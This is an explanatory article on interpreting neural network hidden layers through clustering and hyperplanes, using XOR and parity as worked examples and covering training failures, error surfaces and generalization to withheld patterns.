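# Reading trained neural networks from their hidden states: clustering, hyperplanes and the XOR problem

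## What is a hidden layer, and what is there to read in it?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small, similar calculations. It learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most such networks have at least one hidden layer, a group of units between the input and the output. Every input produces a pattern of activity in that layer, and since the 1980s researchers have studied these patterns to find out what a trained network has learned. Some group similar patterns together, which is called cluster analysis. Others divide the space of possible patterns with flat boundaries called hyperplanes. The usual test case for both methods is XOR ("exclusive or"), a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It is the simplest function that a network cannot compute without a hidden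 layer, and it is small enough to check by hand.

### Units, layers and training

A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is its net input:

net = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

An activation function then converts the net input into the unit's activation, the one number it passes on. In the oldest networks this function was a threshold. The unit was on (activation 1) if the weighted sum exceeded a value θ, and off (activation 0) otherwise. The handbook chapter *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation* treats bias and threshold as interchangeable, because a bias of −θ with a threshold of 0 gives the same unit as a threshold of θ. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used a smooth curve, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−net)), for most of their experiments in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*.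 It rises from nearly 0 for very negative net inputs to 0.5 at zero and nearly 1 for large positive ones.

A layer is a set of units that process the same incoming numbers in parallel. Input units hold the description of a case, and output units hold the answer. Hidden units take their numbers from other units, and nobody supplies correct values for hidden units.

Training sets the weights. The trainer starts with small random weights, presents an example, compares the output with the correct answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. The trainer repeats this over the whole set of examples, often thousands of times. An output unit's error is the difference between its target and its activation. Hidden units have no target, so Rumelhart and his co-authors calculated their share of the error in a backward pass from the output layer towards the input,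 a procedure now called backpropagation. No step of it specifies what any hidden unit should respond to, so the analyst has to find that out afterwards.

### Hidden states as points

An invented network has three input units and a hidden layer of two logistic units. Hidden unit 1 has weights −2, −2 and −4 and a bias of 6. Hidden unit 2 has weights 1, 1 and 1 and a bias of −3. The input 110 (first two input units on, third off) gives unit 1 a net input of −2 − 2 + 6 = 2, which the logistic function turns into 0.881. Unit 2 gets 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, which becomes 0.269. The hidden state for 110 is the list of activation values it produces in the hidden layer, (0.881, 0.269).

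| Input | Net input to unit 1 | Net input to unit 2 | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2 | −1 | (0.881, 0.269) |
| 111 | −2 | 0 | (0.119, 0.500) |
| 001 | 2 | −2 | (0.881, 0.119) |

The activations of two hidden units can be plotted as a point on graph paper, with unit 1 on the horizontal axis and unit 2 on the vertical axis. The sheet is then the layer's activation space, which has one axis for each hidden unit. More generally, the activations across a layer of n units form a vector in an n-dimensional space (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2002, *Connectionism and the Mind*). Nobody can picture 80 dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

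That arithmetic begins with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. To find it for two states, we square the difference in each coordinate, add the squares and take the square root. For 110 and 111 this gives √(0.762² + 0.231²), or about 0.80. The same formula applies to the input patterns if we treat each as a point with three coordinates.

| Pair | Distance between inputs | Distance between hidden states |
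|---|---|---|
| 110 and 111 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 111 and 001 | 1.41 | 0.85 |
| 110 and 001 | 1.73 | 0.15 |

The two columns belong to spaces with different numbers of axes, so we compare the order within each column. The inputs 110 and 001 differ in every position and lie farthest apart, but their hidden states are by far the closest pair. This change from input pattern to hidden state is called a recoding, and it can alter which inputs are near each other.

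### Hyperplanes and linear separability

A threshold unit with two inputs is on wherever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than θ. The points where the sum equals θ form a straight line, with the "on" cases on one side and the "off" cases on the other. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with more than three it is a hyperplane, which is also the general term for all of these. Two classes of points are linearly separable if a single hyperplane can divide them.

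The functions AND (1 when both inputs are 1) and OR (1 when at least one is) both pass this test. Weights of 1 and 1 will do for either, and only the threshold differs:

| Input | Weighted sum | AND (θ = 1.5) | OR (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

On a square whose corners are the four inputs, the AND line separates 11 from the other three corners, and the OR line, parallel to it, separates 00 from the other three. XOR would need a line with 01 and 10 on one side and 00 and 11 on the other, and no straight line does that. Separability also matters for training, because the perceptron rule, an error-correction rule for single threshold units, is guaranteed to find suitable weights whenever the classes are linearly separable.

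An output unit above a hidden layer has its boundary in activation space, because its inputs are the hidden activations. Suppose the invented network has an output unit with weights 2 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5. Its boundary is the line 2h₁ − h₂ = 0.5, where h₁ and h₂ are the two hidden activations. The weighted sum is 1.49 for 110, 1.64 for 001 and −0.26 for 111, so the unit is on for 110 and 001 and off for 111.

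### What a hidden layer adds

Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that networks without hidden units "map similar input patterns to similar output patterns". Patterns are similar here to the extent that they switch on the same units. For example, 110 and 111 have two active units in common, while 110 and 001 have none. This happens because each active input adds its weight to the weighted sum regardless of which other inputs are on, so patterns that share most of their active units also share most of their sum.

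It is only a tendency, since one very large weight on the third input would be enough to separate 110 and 111. But no choice of weights can make the same input raise the sum in one context and lower it in another. XOR requires this, because switching on the second input has to raise the output when the first is off and lower it when the first is on.

This tendency is often useful, because it lets a network handle inputs that were not in its training set. Bechtel and Abrahamsen trained a network with eight input units, eight output units and no hidden layer on four pairs of patterns made of +1s and −1s. They made 50 passes through the set, adding a new random distortion of up to 0.5 to every value each time they presented a pattern. They then presented the clean patterns, which the network had never received, and every output came within 0.2 of the intended value. When they reversed the sign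 of one input unit, which left seven of the eight terms in each output unit's sum unchanged, the outputs were usually still within 0.5 of the intended value, and all but one had the right sign.

The encoding of the inputs determines how much they overlap, and training cannot change it. If the encoding gives similar patterns to cases that need different answers, a network without hidden units may be unable to separate them. How much this limits the network depends on the task. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, got 82% of speech sounds right on a thousand common words without hidden units and 98% with 120 of them, so hyperplanes in the input space were enough to solve most of that problem.

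With a hidden layer, the output depends on how much the hidden states overlap, and training can change that overlap by changing the weights. Rumelhart and his co-authors, following Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 analysis, state that, given enough hidden units, there is always a recoding that supports the required mapping from inputs to outputs. The activation function must be nonlinear, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so a linear hidden layer gains nothing. The result guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

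### Two things to ask of hidden states

To study a trained network, an analyst holds the weights fixed, runs a set of inputs through it and records the hidden state for each. These hidden states form a cloud of points, and the analyst can ask which points lie close together and which side of some boundary each point falls on.

Measuring how close points are to each other requires no knowledge of the output layer. It counts every hidden unit equally, including units that the output layer hardly uses. Asking which side of a boundary a point lies on requires a boundary, either the one that an output unit's weights define or one that the analyst fits to the points.

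Distances and boundaries can group the hidden states differently. Suppose the invented network had another output unit, with weights 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.2, so that it depended on hidden unit 2 alone. The unit would turn on for 110 (0.269) and 111 (0.500) and stay off for 001 (0.119). The states for 110 and 001 are only 0.15 apart, but this boundary would separate them and put 110 on the same side as 111, whose state is more than five times as far away. The groupings can differ because a boundary shows how one output unit divides the states, whereas the distances depend only on how the hidden layer arranges them.

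### Why the weights are hard to read

Hidden states change with each input, while the lasting result of training is in the weights. In a small network without hidden units, one can sometimes read what the network has learned directly from its weights. Bechtel and Abrahamsen repeated an exercise in which a network maps eight inputs to eight outputs by copying the first six values and swapping the last two. The trained weights show this rule. For the first six units, the weight from each input to the matching output lies between 54 and 62. For the last two, the matching weights are −60 and −54, and the weights from each input to the other's output are 52 and 62. The rule is readable because each weight connects an input and an output whose meanings are known.

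A hidden unit has no such label, and a weight that leads to it has little meaning by itself. In the invented network, the weight from the third input to hidden unit 1 is −4, but this input alone does not switch the unit off. For 001, where only the third input is on, the unit's activation is 0.881, because the bias of 6 outweighs the −4. For 111, the three inputs together switch the unit off. The effect on the output then depends on another set of weights.

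Very different sets of weights can also compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the outputs, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. A layer of n units has n! possible orderings, which is more than 10¹¹⁸ for 80 units. In a network with several hidden layers, the numbers for each layer multiply, according to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026). If the activation function is tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also leaves the output unchanged.

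Neither renaming nor mirroring an axis changes the distances between hidden states. This is an advantage of working with states, but it doesn't extend to every change that preserves the network's function. Zhao and colleagues describe a rescaling for units that pass on their net input when it is positive and give 0 otherwise. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the function the same, but it makes the unit's axis ten times as long, which changes the distances.

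When Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained three networks from different random starting weights, the final weights were "completely different", but the hidden states fell into the same main groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* notes that the distinction between vowels and consonants in this work appeared as two characteristic patterns across all the hidden units, with no single unit for either. Studying the weights that lead to one important unit would therefore not have helped.

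Much the same is true of large models today. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write that earlier research found substantial structure in the intermediate states of networks but made little progress on how the weights compute with them. They split the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple components and look for the few that matter on a given input. Even so, they interpret components that are each spread over a whole matrix, never single weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) argues for using the activations again, because a matrix can be split in many ways and the weights alone do not determine which components the model uses on the inputs it receives.

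## How does a hidden layer solve XOR?

### Why one threshold unit cannot compute it

To compute XOR, a single threshold unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ would have to meet one condition for each input.

| Input | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 01 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 10 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 11 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the conditions for 01 and 10 gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The condition for 00 means θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least θ, and w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ. But the condition for 11 requires w₁ + w₂ to be at most θ. No choice of weights and threshold meets all four conditions, so no training procedure can find one.

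A logistic unit has the same limit. Its activation is above 0.5 exactly when its net input is above 0, so the same contradiction follows, with −b in place of θ. Both units fail because the net inputs for 00 and 11 add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do those for 01 and 10. A unit therefore can't give both members of one pair a higher net input than both members of the other.

*Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits Minsky and Papert (1969) with first observing that XOR is not linearly separable. Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, lists all 16 functions of two binary inputs, and a single threshold unit can compute every one except XOR and its complement, which outputs 1 when the inputs are equal. Hidden units remove this limit, but in 1969, as Rumelhart and colleagues note, nobody had a learning rule for them that matched the perceptron rule's simplicity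 and guarantees.

### One hidden unit that detects 11

Before training anything, Rumelhart and colleagues built a solution by hand with a single hidden unit. Each input unit connects to both the hidden unit and the output unit, and all four connections have a weight of 1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it computes AND. Its weight to the output unit is −2, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

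| Input | Sum at hidden unit | Hidden unit | Sum at output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The direct connections alone would make the output unit compute OR, which gives the right answer for every input except 11. The hidden unit turns on only for that input, and the −2 it sends to the output unit cancels the two 1s from the direct connections.

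The hidden unit acts as a third input to the output unit, which receives 000, 010, 100 and 111 instead of 00, 01, 10 and 11. The plane x₁ + x₂ − 2h = 0.5, where h is the hidden activation, divides these four points correctly. If the third value were supplied as an external input, the network would not need a hidden unit.

These three-number points are the ones to examine because the hidden activation alone is 0 for 00, 01 and 10. Without the direct connections, the output unit could not distinguish 00 from 01 and 10, which need an output of 1.

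### Two hidden units, OR and AND

The direct connections become unnecessary if a second hidden unit computes OR. Both hidden units have input weights of 1, with a threshold of 0.5 for OR and 1.5 for AND. The output unit has a weight of 1 from the OR unit, a weight of −1 from the AND unit and a threshold of 0.5, so it comes on when exactly one input is on.

| Input | Hidden state (OR, AND) | Sum at output unit | Output |
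|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The inputs 01 and 10 now produce the same hidden state, so the network must give them the same output. Some accounts, such as *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), use NAND (the complement of AND) instead of AND, which only mirrors one axis of the activation space.

The distances show what each recoding changes.

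| Pair | Same output? | Inputs | Inputs plus AND unit | OR and AND units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 11 | yes | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| 01 and 10 | yes | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.00 |
| 00 and 01 | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 00 and 10 | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 01 and 11 | no | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 10 and 11 | no | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Both recodings make the classes linearly separable, but 00 and 11, which share an output, do not form a cluster because they are still the farthest apart. Adding the AND unit to the inputs moves them even farther from each other. Grouping the OR/AND states by distance would put 01 and 10 together and then add either 00 or 11, so it would never pair 00 with 11.

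A straight boundary can separate the two XOR classes only if the segment from 00 to 11 does not meet the segment from 01 to 10, because a shared point would have to be on both sides of the boundary. On the input square, the segments cross at (0.5, 0.5). In the OR/AND space, the midpoint of 00 and 11 is still (0.5, 0.5), but 01 and 10 are both at (1, 0), and the line h₁ − h₂ = 0.5 passes between. In the hand-built network with one hidden unit, the midpoint of 00 and 11 is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the midpoint of 01 and 10 is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The hidden unit only has to move the two segments apart, and it can do this without bringing the ends of either segment closer together.

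### Why one hidden layer cannot turn the classes into clusters

No choice of weights in a single hidden layer can bring 00 and 11 together and also bring 01 and 10 together. This holds for every unit whose activation never falls as its net input rises, including threshold, logistic, tanh and ReLU units (a ReLU unit outputs its net input if that is positive and 0 otherwise).

Because the two pairs have the same total net input, a unit's highest and lowest net inputs always fall on two inputs from the same class. Suppose we measure all four activations from the lowest, and call the highest t and the remaining two u and v. The squared distances along this unit's axis are then:

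- t² and (u − v)² for the two pairs that share an output
- u², v², (t − u)² and (t − v)² for the four pairs that do not

Twice the sum of the same-output terms, minus the sum of the others, is 2u(t − v) + 2v(t − u). This can't be negative, since neither u nor v is greater than t. There are half as many same-output pairs as other pairs, so their average squared distance is at least as large. Squared distances across a layer are sums over its units, so the result holds for a hidden layer of any size. The OR/AND network reaches this limit, with both averages equal to 1.

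Trained networks fit this result. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer to classify points scattered around four centres. When the centres formed an XOR square, the similarities between hidden states matched the output classes poorly for both tanh and ReLU units. When the centres were instead all equally far from one another, so that a hyperplane could already separate the classes in the input space, tanh networks arranged their hidden states largely by class, while ReLU networks kept more of the arrangement of the inputs.

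### The network that training found in 1986

Rumelhart and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden unit and direct connections. It reached a solution after 558 sweeps through the four patterns with a learning rate of 0.5 (the learning rate scales each weight change). They used 0.1 and 0.9 as targets because a logistic unit can reach 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights.

The weights from the inputs were both −6.4 to the hidden unit and both −4.2 to the output unit. The weight from the hidden unit to the output unit was −9.4, and the output bias was 6.3. With a hidden bias of 2.2, the network's outputs are close to their targets for all four input pairs.

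| Input | Net input to hidden unit | Hidden activation | Net input to output unit | Output | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2.2 | 0.900 | −2.16 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 01 | −4.2 | 0.015 | 1.96 | 0.88 | 0.9 |
| 10 | −4.2 | 0.015 | 1.96 | 0.88 | 0.9 |
| 11 | −10.6 | 0.000 | −2.10 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

The hidden unit turns on when both inputs are off, and it then turns the output unit off. For 11, the two direct weights turn the output unit off. Rumelhart and colleagues called this a sort of mirror image of their hand-built network, and the arithmetic supports that description. Swapping 0 and 1 in both inputs leaves XOR unchanged, so every solution has a counterpart in which each unit responds to the swapped inputs. The swap turns a detector of 11 into a detector of 00 and gives the hand-built output unit weights of −1, −1 and −2 and a bias of 1.5. Dividing the trained output unit's weights and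 bias by 4.2 gives −1, −1, −2.2 and 1.5, which nearly match.

The distances between the points that the output unit receives are also close to a mirror image.

| Pair | Same output? | Inputs | Inputs plus trained hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 11 | yes | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| 01 and 10 | yes | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 00 and 01, 00 and 10 | no | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| 01 and 11, 10 and 11 | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |

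00 and 11 are again the farthest apart. The closest pairs are 11 with 01 and 11 with 10. The inputs in each pair need opposite outputs, so a point's nearest neighbour is a poor guide to its output.

### Two different recodings from the same architecture

With two hidden units and no direct connections, training can reach recodings that look quite unlike each other. Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, studied this network with logistic units, which has nine weights and biases, and published several sets of trained values. They found one set by backpropagation. For another, they changed the values at random and kept only the changes that lowered the error. Running the four inputs through both networks gives these hidden states:

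| Input | Found by backpropagation | Found by random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0.91, 1.00) | (0.02, 0.03) |
| 01 | (0.02, 0.89) | (0.87, 0.00) |
| 10 | (0.02, 0.89) | (0.00, 0.91) |
| 11 | (0.00, 0.10) | (0.01, 0.02) |

Backpropagation again produced one unit that fires when neither input is on and another that fires unless both inputs are on. This network merges 01 and 10 and leaves 00 and 11 farther apart than any other pair, at a distance of 1.28. In the network found by random changes, each hidden unit fires when one particular input is on and the other is off. There, 00 and 11 are only 0.01 apart, while 01 and 10 are 1.25 apart. Both networks solve XOR, and each merges one class and leaves the other spread out.

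Threshold units show the same division exactly. Two hidden units and an output unit can each compute any of 14 functions, which makes 2,744 combinations, and Bland found that 16 of these compute XOR. In eight of the 16, 01 and 10 share a hidden state, and in the other eight, 00 and 11 do. None of them merges both pairs, because a hidden unit would then have to compute XOR by itself. Bland also calculated that these solutions occupy about 0.08% of the space of possible weights, if every weight is equally likely to take any value within a fixed range, so random weights would almost never solve the problem.

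The recoding that merges 00 and 11 also appears in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025), where a network reaches it after two hidden layers, the first with four ReLU units and the second with two. For these four points, a single layer of two ReLU units is enough to produce the same states. With net inputs x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, the units send 00 and 11 to (0, 0), 10 to (1, 0) and 01 to (0, 1).

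In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions, which fell into two families. For each solution, they tabulated the similarities between hidden states. Tables from different families were nearly uncorrelated, even though all six networks gave the right answers.

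### When training fails

Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, and only two runs failed. Both used a network with two hidden units and no direct connections, which answered 00 and 10 correctly but gave 0.5 for 01 and 11. The network had received each pattern 6,587 times at a learning rate of 0.25, and further training only made the weights larger.

The network failed because both hidden units came on whenever the second input was on, whatever the first input was. Inputs 01 and 11 therefore had the same hidden state, and no output weights could give them the different answers they need. With both hidden units on, the output weights of −4.5 and 5.3 and the bias of −0.8 added up to 0, which produces an output of 0.5. That output minimizes the total squared error when one target is 0 and the other is 1.

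They took this state for a local minimum of the error surface, which is the error plotted as a height above the space of all possible weights. At a local minimum, no small change of the weights lowers the error, although a lower error exists elsewhere. A saddle point is also level, but the surface slopes down from it in at least one direction, so training can move away from it.

Researchers disputed for years whether the error surface for XOR has local minima. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, recount that in 1991 Lisboa and Perantonis identified the points where the surface is level and judged, partly from simulations, that some were local minima. Later proofs corrected that judgment.

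In *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers proved that, for the network with one hidden unit and direct connections, every stationary point with an error above zero is a saddle point. These saddle points take up no volume in the space of weights, so training reaches a correct solution in the limit with probability one. This agrees with the 1986 runs, in which that architecture never failed.

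Hamey (1998) proved in *XOR has no local minima* that the error surface of the network with two hidden units has none. A year later, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers described whole regions of local minima in *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network*. They counted a point as a local minimum if no neighbouring point has a lower error, so a perfectly flat region qualifies. Such regions occur where hidden units saturate, meaning that they are so far on or off that their activation no longer responds to small changes. The two results are compatible because a logistic unit saturates completely only at infinite weights, and from every finite point a path leads to zero error with the error falling all the way.

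This probably explains the failed runs of 1986 too. Both hidden units were on for 01 and 11, and the weights kept growing without any improvement, as they would if the minimum lay at infinity. Limited precision makes the problem worse, because the computer rounds a very slight slope to zero. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers say this is why experiments with higher precision find fewer apparent local minima.

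Training can be very slow even when there is a downhill path. In the backpropagation run that Yang and colleagues describe, the error stayed near 0.25, the value a network gets by outputting 0.5 for every input, for about 70,000 rounds of four examples. During this plateau the two hidden units behaved almost identically, so the network effectively had little more than one hidden unit. The error dropped suddenly once the units began to differ. The starting weights were tiny, between 0 and 0.1, which helps explain the delay. Fukumizu and Amari warn that a plateau is easy to mistake for a local minimum.

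Failure rates therefore depend heavily on how training begins and how long it is allowed to run. In cybertronai's replication, *XOR*, 25 of 30 networks with two hidden units succeeded within 5,000 sweeps, as did 29 of 30 networks with one hidden unit and direct connections. Bland reproduces figures from a 1991 study by Hirose and colleagues, who varied the range of the starting weights. Every run failed when the weights started within ±0.05, none failed within ±0.5 or ±1, and half failed within ±5.

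Extra hidden units usually speed up training. In tests by Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, networks with two hidden units needed about 245 presentations on average, and networks with 32 needed about 120. But extra units don't guarantee a better error surface. In *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers found a region of local minima with nonzero error for three hidden units. Mehta, Zhao and colleagues also found poor minima in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, but they had added a penalty for large weights to the error. They caution that studies which define the error differently may not be comparable.

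### Parity: counting the inputs

XOR is the two-input case of parity, in which the output is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Both XOR and longer versions are hard because changing any single input changes the output. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on parity with two to eight inputs and found that the hidden units learned to count the inputs that were 1.

In the idealised form of their solution, a network with N inputs has N hidden units. The first turns on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are, and so on up to N. The weights to the output unit alternate between 1 and −1, so the weighted sum is 1 when an odd number of inputs are on and 0 when an even number are. With N = 2, this is the OR/AND network.

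One of their networks, with four inputs and four hidden units, reached its solution after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns. The trained network counted the inputs that were off.

| Inputs on | Number of patterns | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1111 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1011 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1010 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0010 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0000 | 0 |

The hidden layer reduces the 16 input patterns to five states, which depend only on how many inputs are on. Each additional input that is on turns off one more hidden unit. Output weights of −1, −1, 1 and 1 with a threshold of 0.5 would produce the correct answer, because the weighted sums for the five states are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

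The distance between two hidden states also depends on how much their counts of active inputs differ. States whose counts differ by one are 1.00 apart and need opposite answers, while states whose counts differ by two are 1.41 apart and share an answer. The states for zero and four active inputs also share an answer and are the farthest apart, at 2.00. A single hyperplane separates the odd counts from the even ones, even though every state's nearest neighbours belong to the other class. The training set contained all 16 patterns, so this run gives no evidence that a network would learn the counting rule from only some of them.

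## Can a network discover the right recoding from examples?

### Regularities that appear only after a recoding

A network trained on every possible input only has to reproduce a table of inputs and outputs. To give correct outputs for new inputs, it has to learn some regularity from its training examples. In *Trading Spaces*, Clark and Thornton (1993) distinguished two types of regularity. A type-1 regularity is visible in the raw examples as a link between particular input values and particular outputs. A type-2 regularity becomes visible only after the inputs are recoded. Their illustration has two inputs, one output and six examples.

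| x₁ | x₂ | Difference between x₁ and x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither input predicts the output well by itself. For each value of x₁, the output is 1 half the time. When x₂ is 2, the output is 1 in two cases out of three, and when x₂ is 1, in one case out of three. But the difference between the inputs predicts the output perfectly. The output is 1 when they differ by 1, and 0 when they differ by 0 or 2.

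Measuring regularity by frequencies differs from testing whether the classes are linearly separable. The difference fully determines the output, but no single threshold on it separates the value 1 from both 0 and 2, so a network that had computed the difference would still need another hidden unit.

Parity has no type-1 regularity. If we fix every input except one, two patterns remain, and they have opposite outputs because changing a single input always changes the parity. The output is therefore 1 half the time. If we leave more inputs free, the patterns still divide into such pairs, so the frequency is again 0.5. Knowing some of the inputs therefore doesn't help us predict the output unless we know all of them. With OR, knowing that one input is on is enough to determine the output.

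Clark and Thornton argued that no learner can find type-2 regularities by blind search, because the possible recodings include every computable function of the inputs. Backpropagation narrows the search, but only by assuming that the network's fixed architecture can express the right recoding and that gradient descent can reach it. They proposed that learners find these recodings in stages, using the solution to each task as a new input for the next. In their poker example, the raw inputs are the numbers and suits of the cards in two hands, and the output is 1 if the first hand wins. A learner that already has detectors for a straight and for two pairs has a much easier problem than one that has only the cards.

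### Parity with one pattern withheld

To test backpropagation on a type-2 problem, Clark and Thornton trained networks with a wide range of architectures on 4-bit parity, withholding four of the 16 patterns at random. Training error usually fell to zero within 1,000 sweeps, but performance on the withheld patterns never rose much above chance.

The 1997 version of the paper withheld only one pattern. It varied the hidden layer from 3 to 80 units and, for each size tested, collected ten runs in which the network learned all 15 training patterns. All of these networks got the withheld pattern wrong.

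That is worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. The frequencies explain why. Suppose the withheld pattern is 1111, whose correct output is 0, and count the training patterns that match it on some chosen inputs:

| Inputs that must match 1111 | Training patterns left | Output 0 (right for 1111) | Output 1 (wrong for 1111) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| any one | 7 | 3 | 4 |
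| any two | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| any three | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Withholding a pattern creates type-1 regularities that the full table lacks, and all of them favour the wrong answer. They get stronger as more inputs are considered. The same counts hold whichever pattern is withheld, with the outputs swapped where necessary.

### Was the test fair?

In a published commentary on the 1997 paper, Damper objected that it is unfair to expect the network to generalise here. His reasoning is sound, because exactly two functions with binary outputs fit the 15 training patterns: parity, and a function that differs from parity only on the missing pattern. The examples give no reason to choose one over the other. People prefer parity because it has a short description, but nobody built that preference into the network.

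This does not explain why the networks all learned the same function. In *Constraining Solution Space to Improve Generalization*, another of the commentaries, Bullinaria tested whether backpropagation was the cause by replacing it with random search. He drew all 25 weights and biases of a network with four hidden units at random, between −16 and 16, and kept any set that got all 15 training patterns right. It took 11.8 billion attempts to find 20 such sets, and all 20 were wrong on the missing pattern. His explanation is that the missing pattern's nearest neighbours all have the opposite output, and a random hyperplane is likely to leave the pattern on the same side as them.

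Twenty solutions are a small sample, and as many as one solution in seven could still be right, but the result makes it hard to blame the learning rule.

Bullinaria then required each hidden unit to have the same weight from every input, which left 13 free values. Finding 20 solutions took 16.3 million attempts, about 700 times fewer than without this constraint. He states that the symmetry guarantees the right answer on the missing pattern. With equal weights, the hidden state depends only on how many inputs are on, so a missing 0011 must get the same output as 0101. But the guarantee doesn't cover 0000 or 1111, because no other pattern has the same number of inputs on. If one of them is missing, no training pattern determines its output.

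Using a different kind of unit also changes the result. Berkeley (1997), in *A Strategy for Handling Type-2 Problems*, used "value units", whose activation is high only when the net input is close to a particular value. Each network had a single hidden unit. Berkeley withheld each of the 16 patterns in turn and trained 11 networks on the rest, 176 networks in all. Of these, 97 learned their training patterns, and 63% of the 97 were right on the withheld one. That is only moderately better than chance, but the earlier networks had always failed.

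The equal weights and the value units each add an assumption that happens to suit parity. Bullinaria concluded that the line between type-1 and type-2 problems is rather fuzzy, since constraints on the weights can achieve some of what Clark and Thornton attributed to recoding. That seems right about learning, because how hard a problem is to learn depends on the learner as well as on the frequencies in the training set.

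### The fit that networks prefer

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) ask what networks do on a part of the input space that is left out of training entirely. They accept that "all bets are off" for correctness there, and study which wrong answers to expect.

They write the two binary values as 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. XOR then becomes the product x₀x₁, which is −1 when exactly one input is −1. Any function of such inputs is a sum of products like this, each with its own coefficient, and the degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. If training omits the case in which both inputs are −1, a function of degree 1 fits everything else:

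| Which inputs are −1 | XOR: x₀x₁ | Lower-degree fit: x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 |
| only x₁ | −1 | −1 |
| only x₀ | −1 | −1 |
| both (withheld) | 1 | −3 |

A Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and a random features model both trained on this problem with 13 irrelevant inputs added. In a random features model, the hidden weights keep their random starting values and only the output weights are trained. Both networks learned functions very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1, which has the wrong sign on the withheld case.

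The same algebra applies to the 4-bit test. Every function that agrees with parity on 15 patterns equals parity plus some multiple of a function that is 1 on the withheld pattern and 0 elsewhere. In that second function, the four-way product has a coefficient of 1/16 or −1/16. Cancelling the four-way product in parity therefore changes the value at the withheld pattern by 16, from 1 to −15 or from −1 to 15. A network that fit the 15 patterns with the lowest-degree function would get the withheld pattern wrong, whichever one Clark and Thornton chose.

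The proofs cover random features models and some linear networks. In experiments with ordinary multilayer networks the preference was weaker, and some of the higher-degree products remained. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports an exception, a Transformer that learned the AND of all its inputs even though the last five never varied during training. The lowest-degree fit would ignore those five, but an AND over the whole input is easier for a Transformer to compute, so which fit is simplest depends on the architecture.

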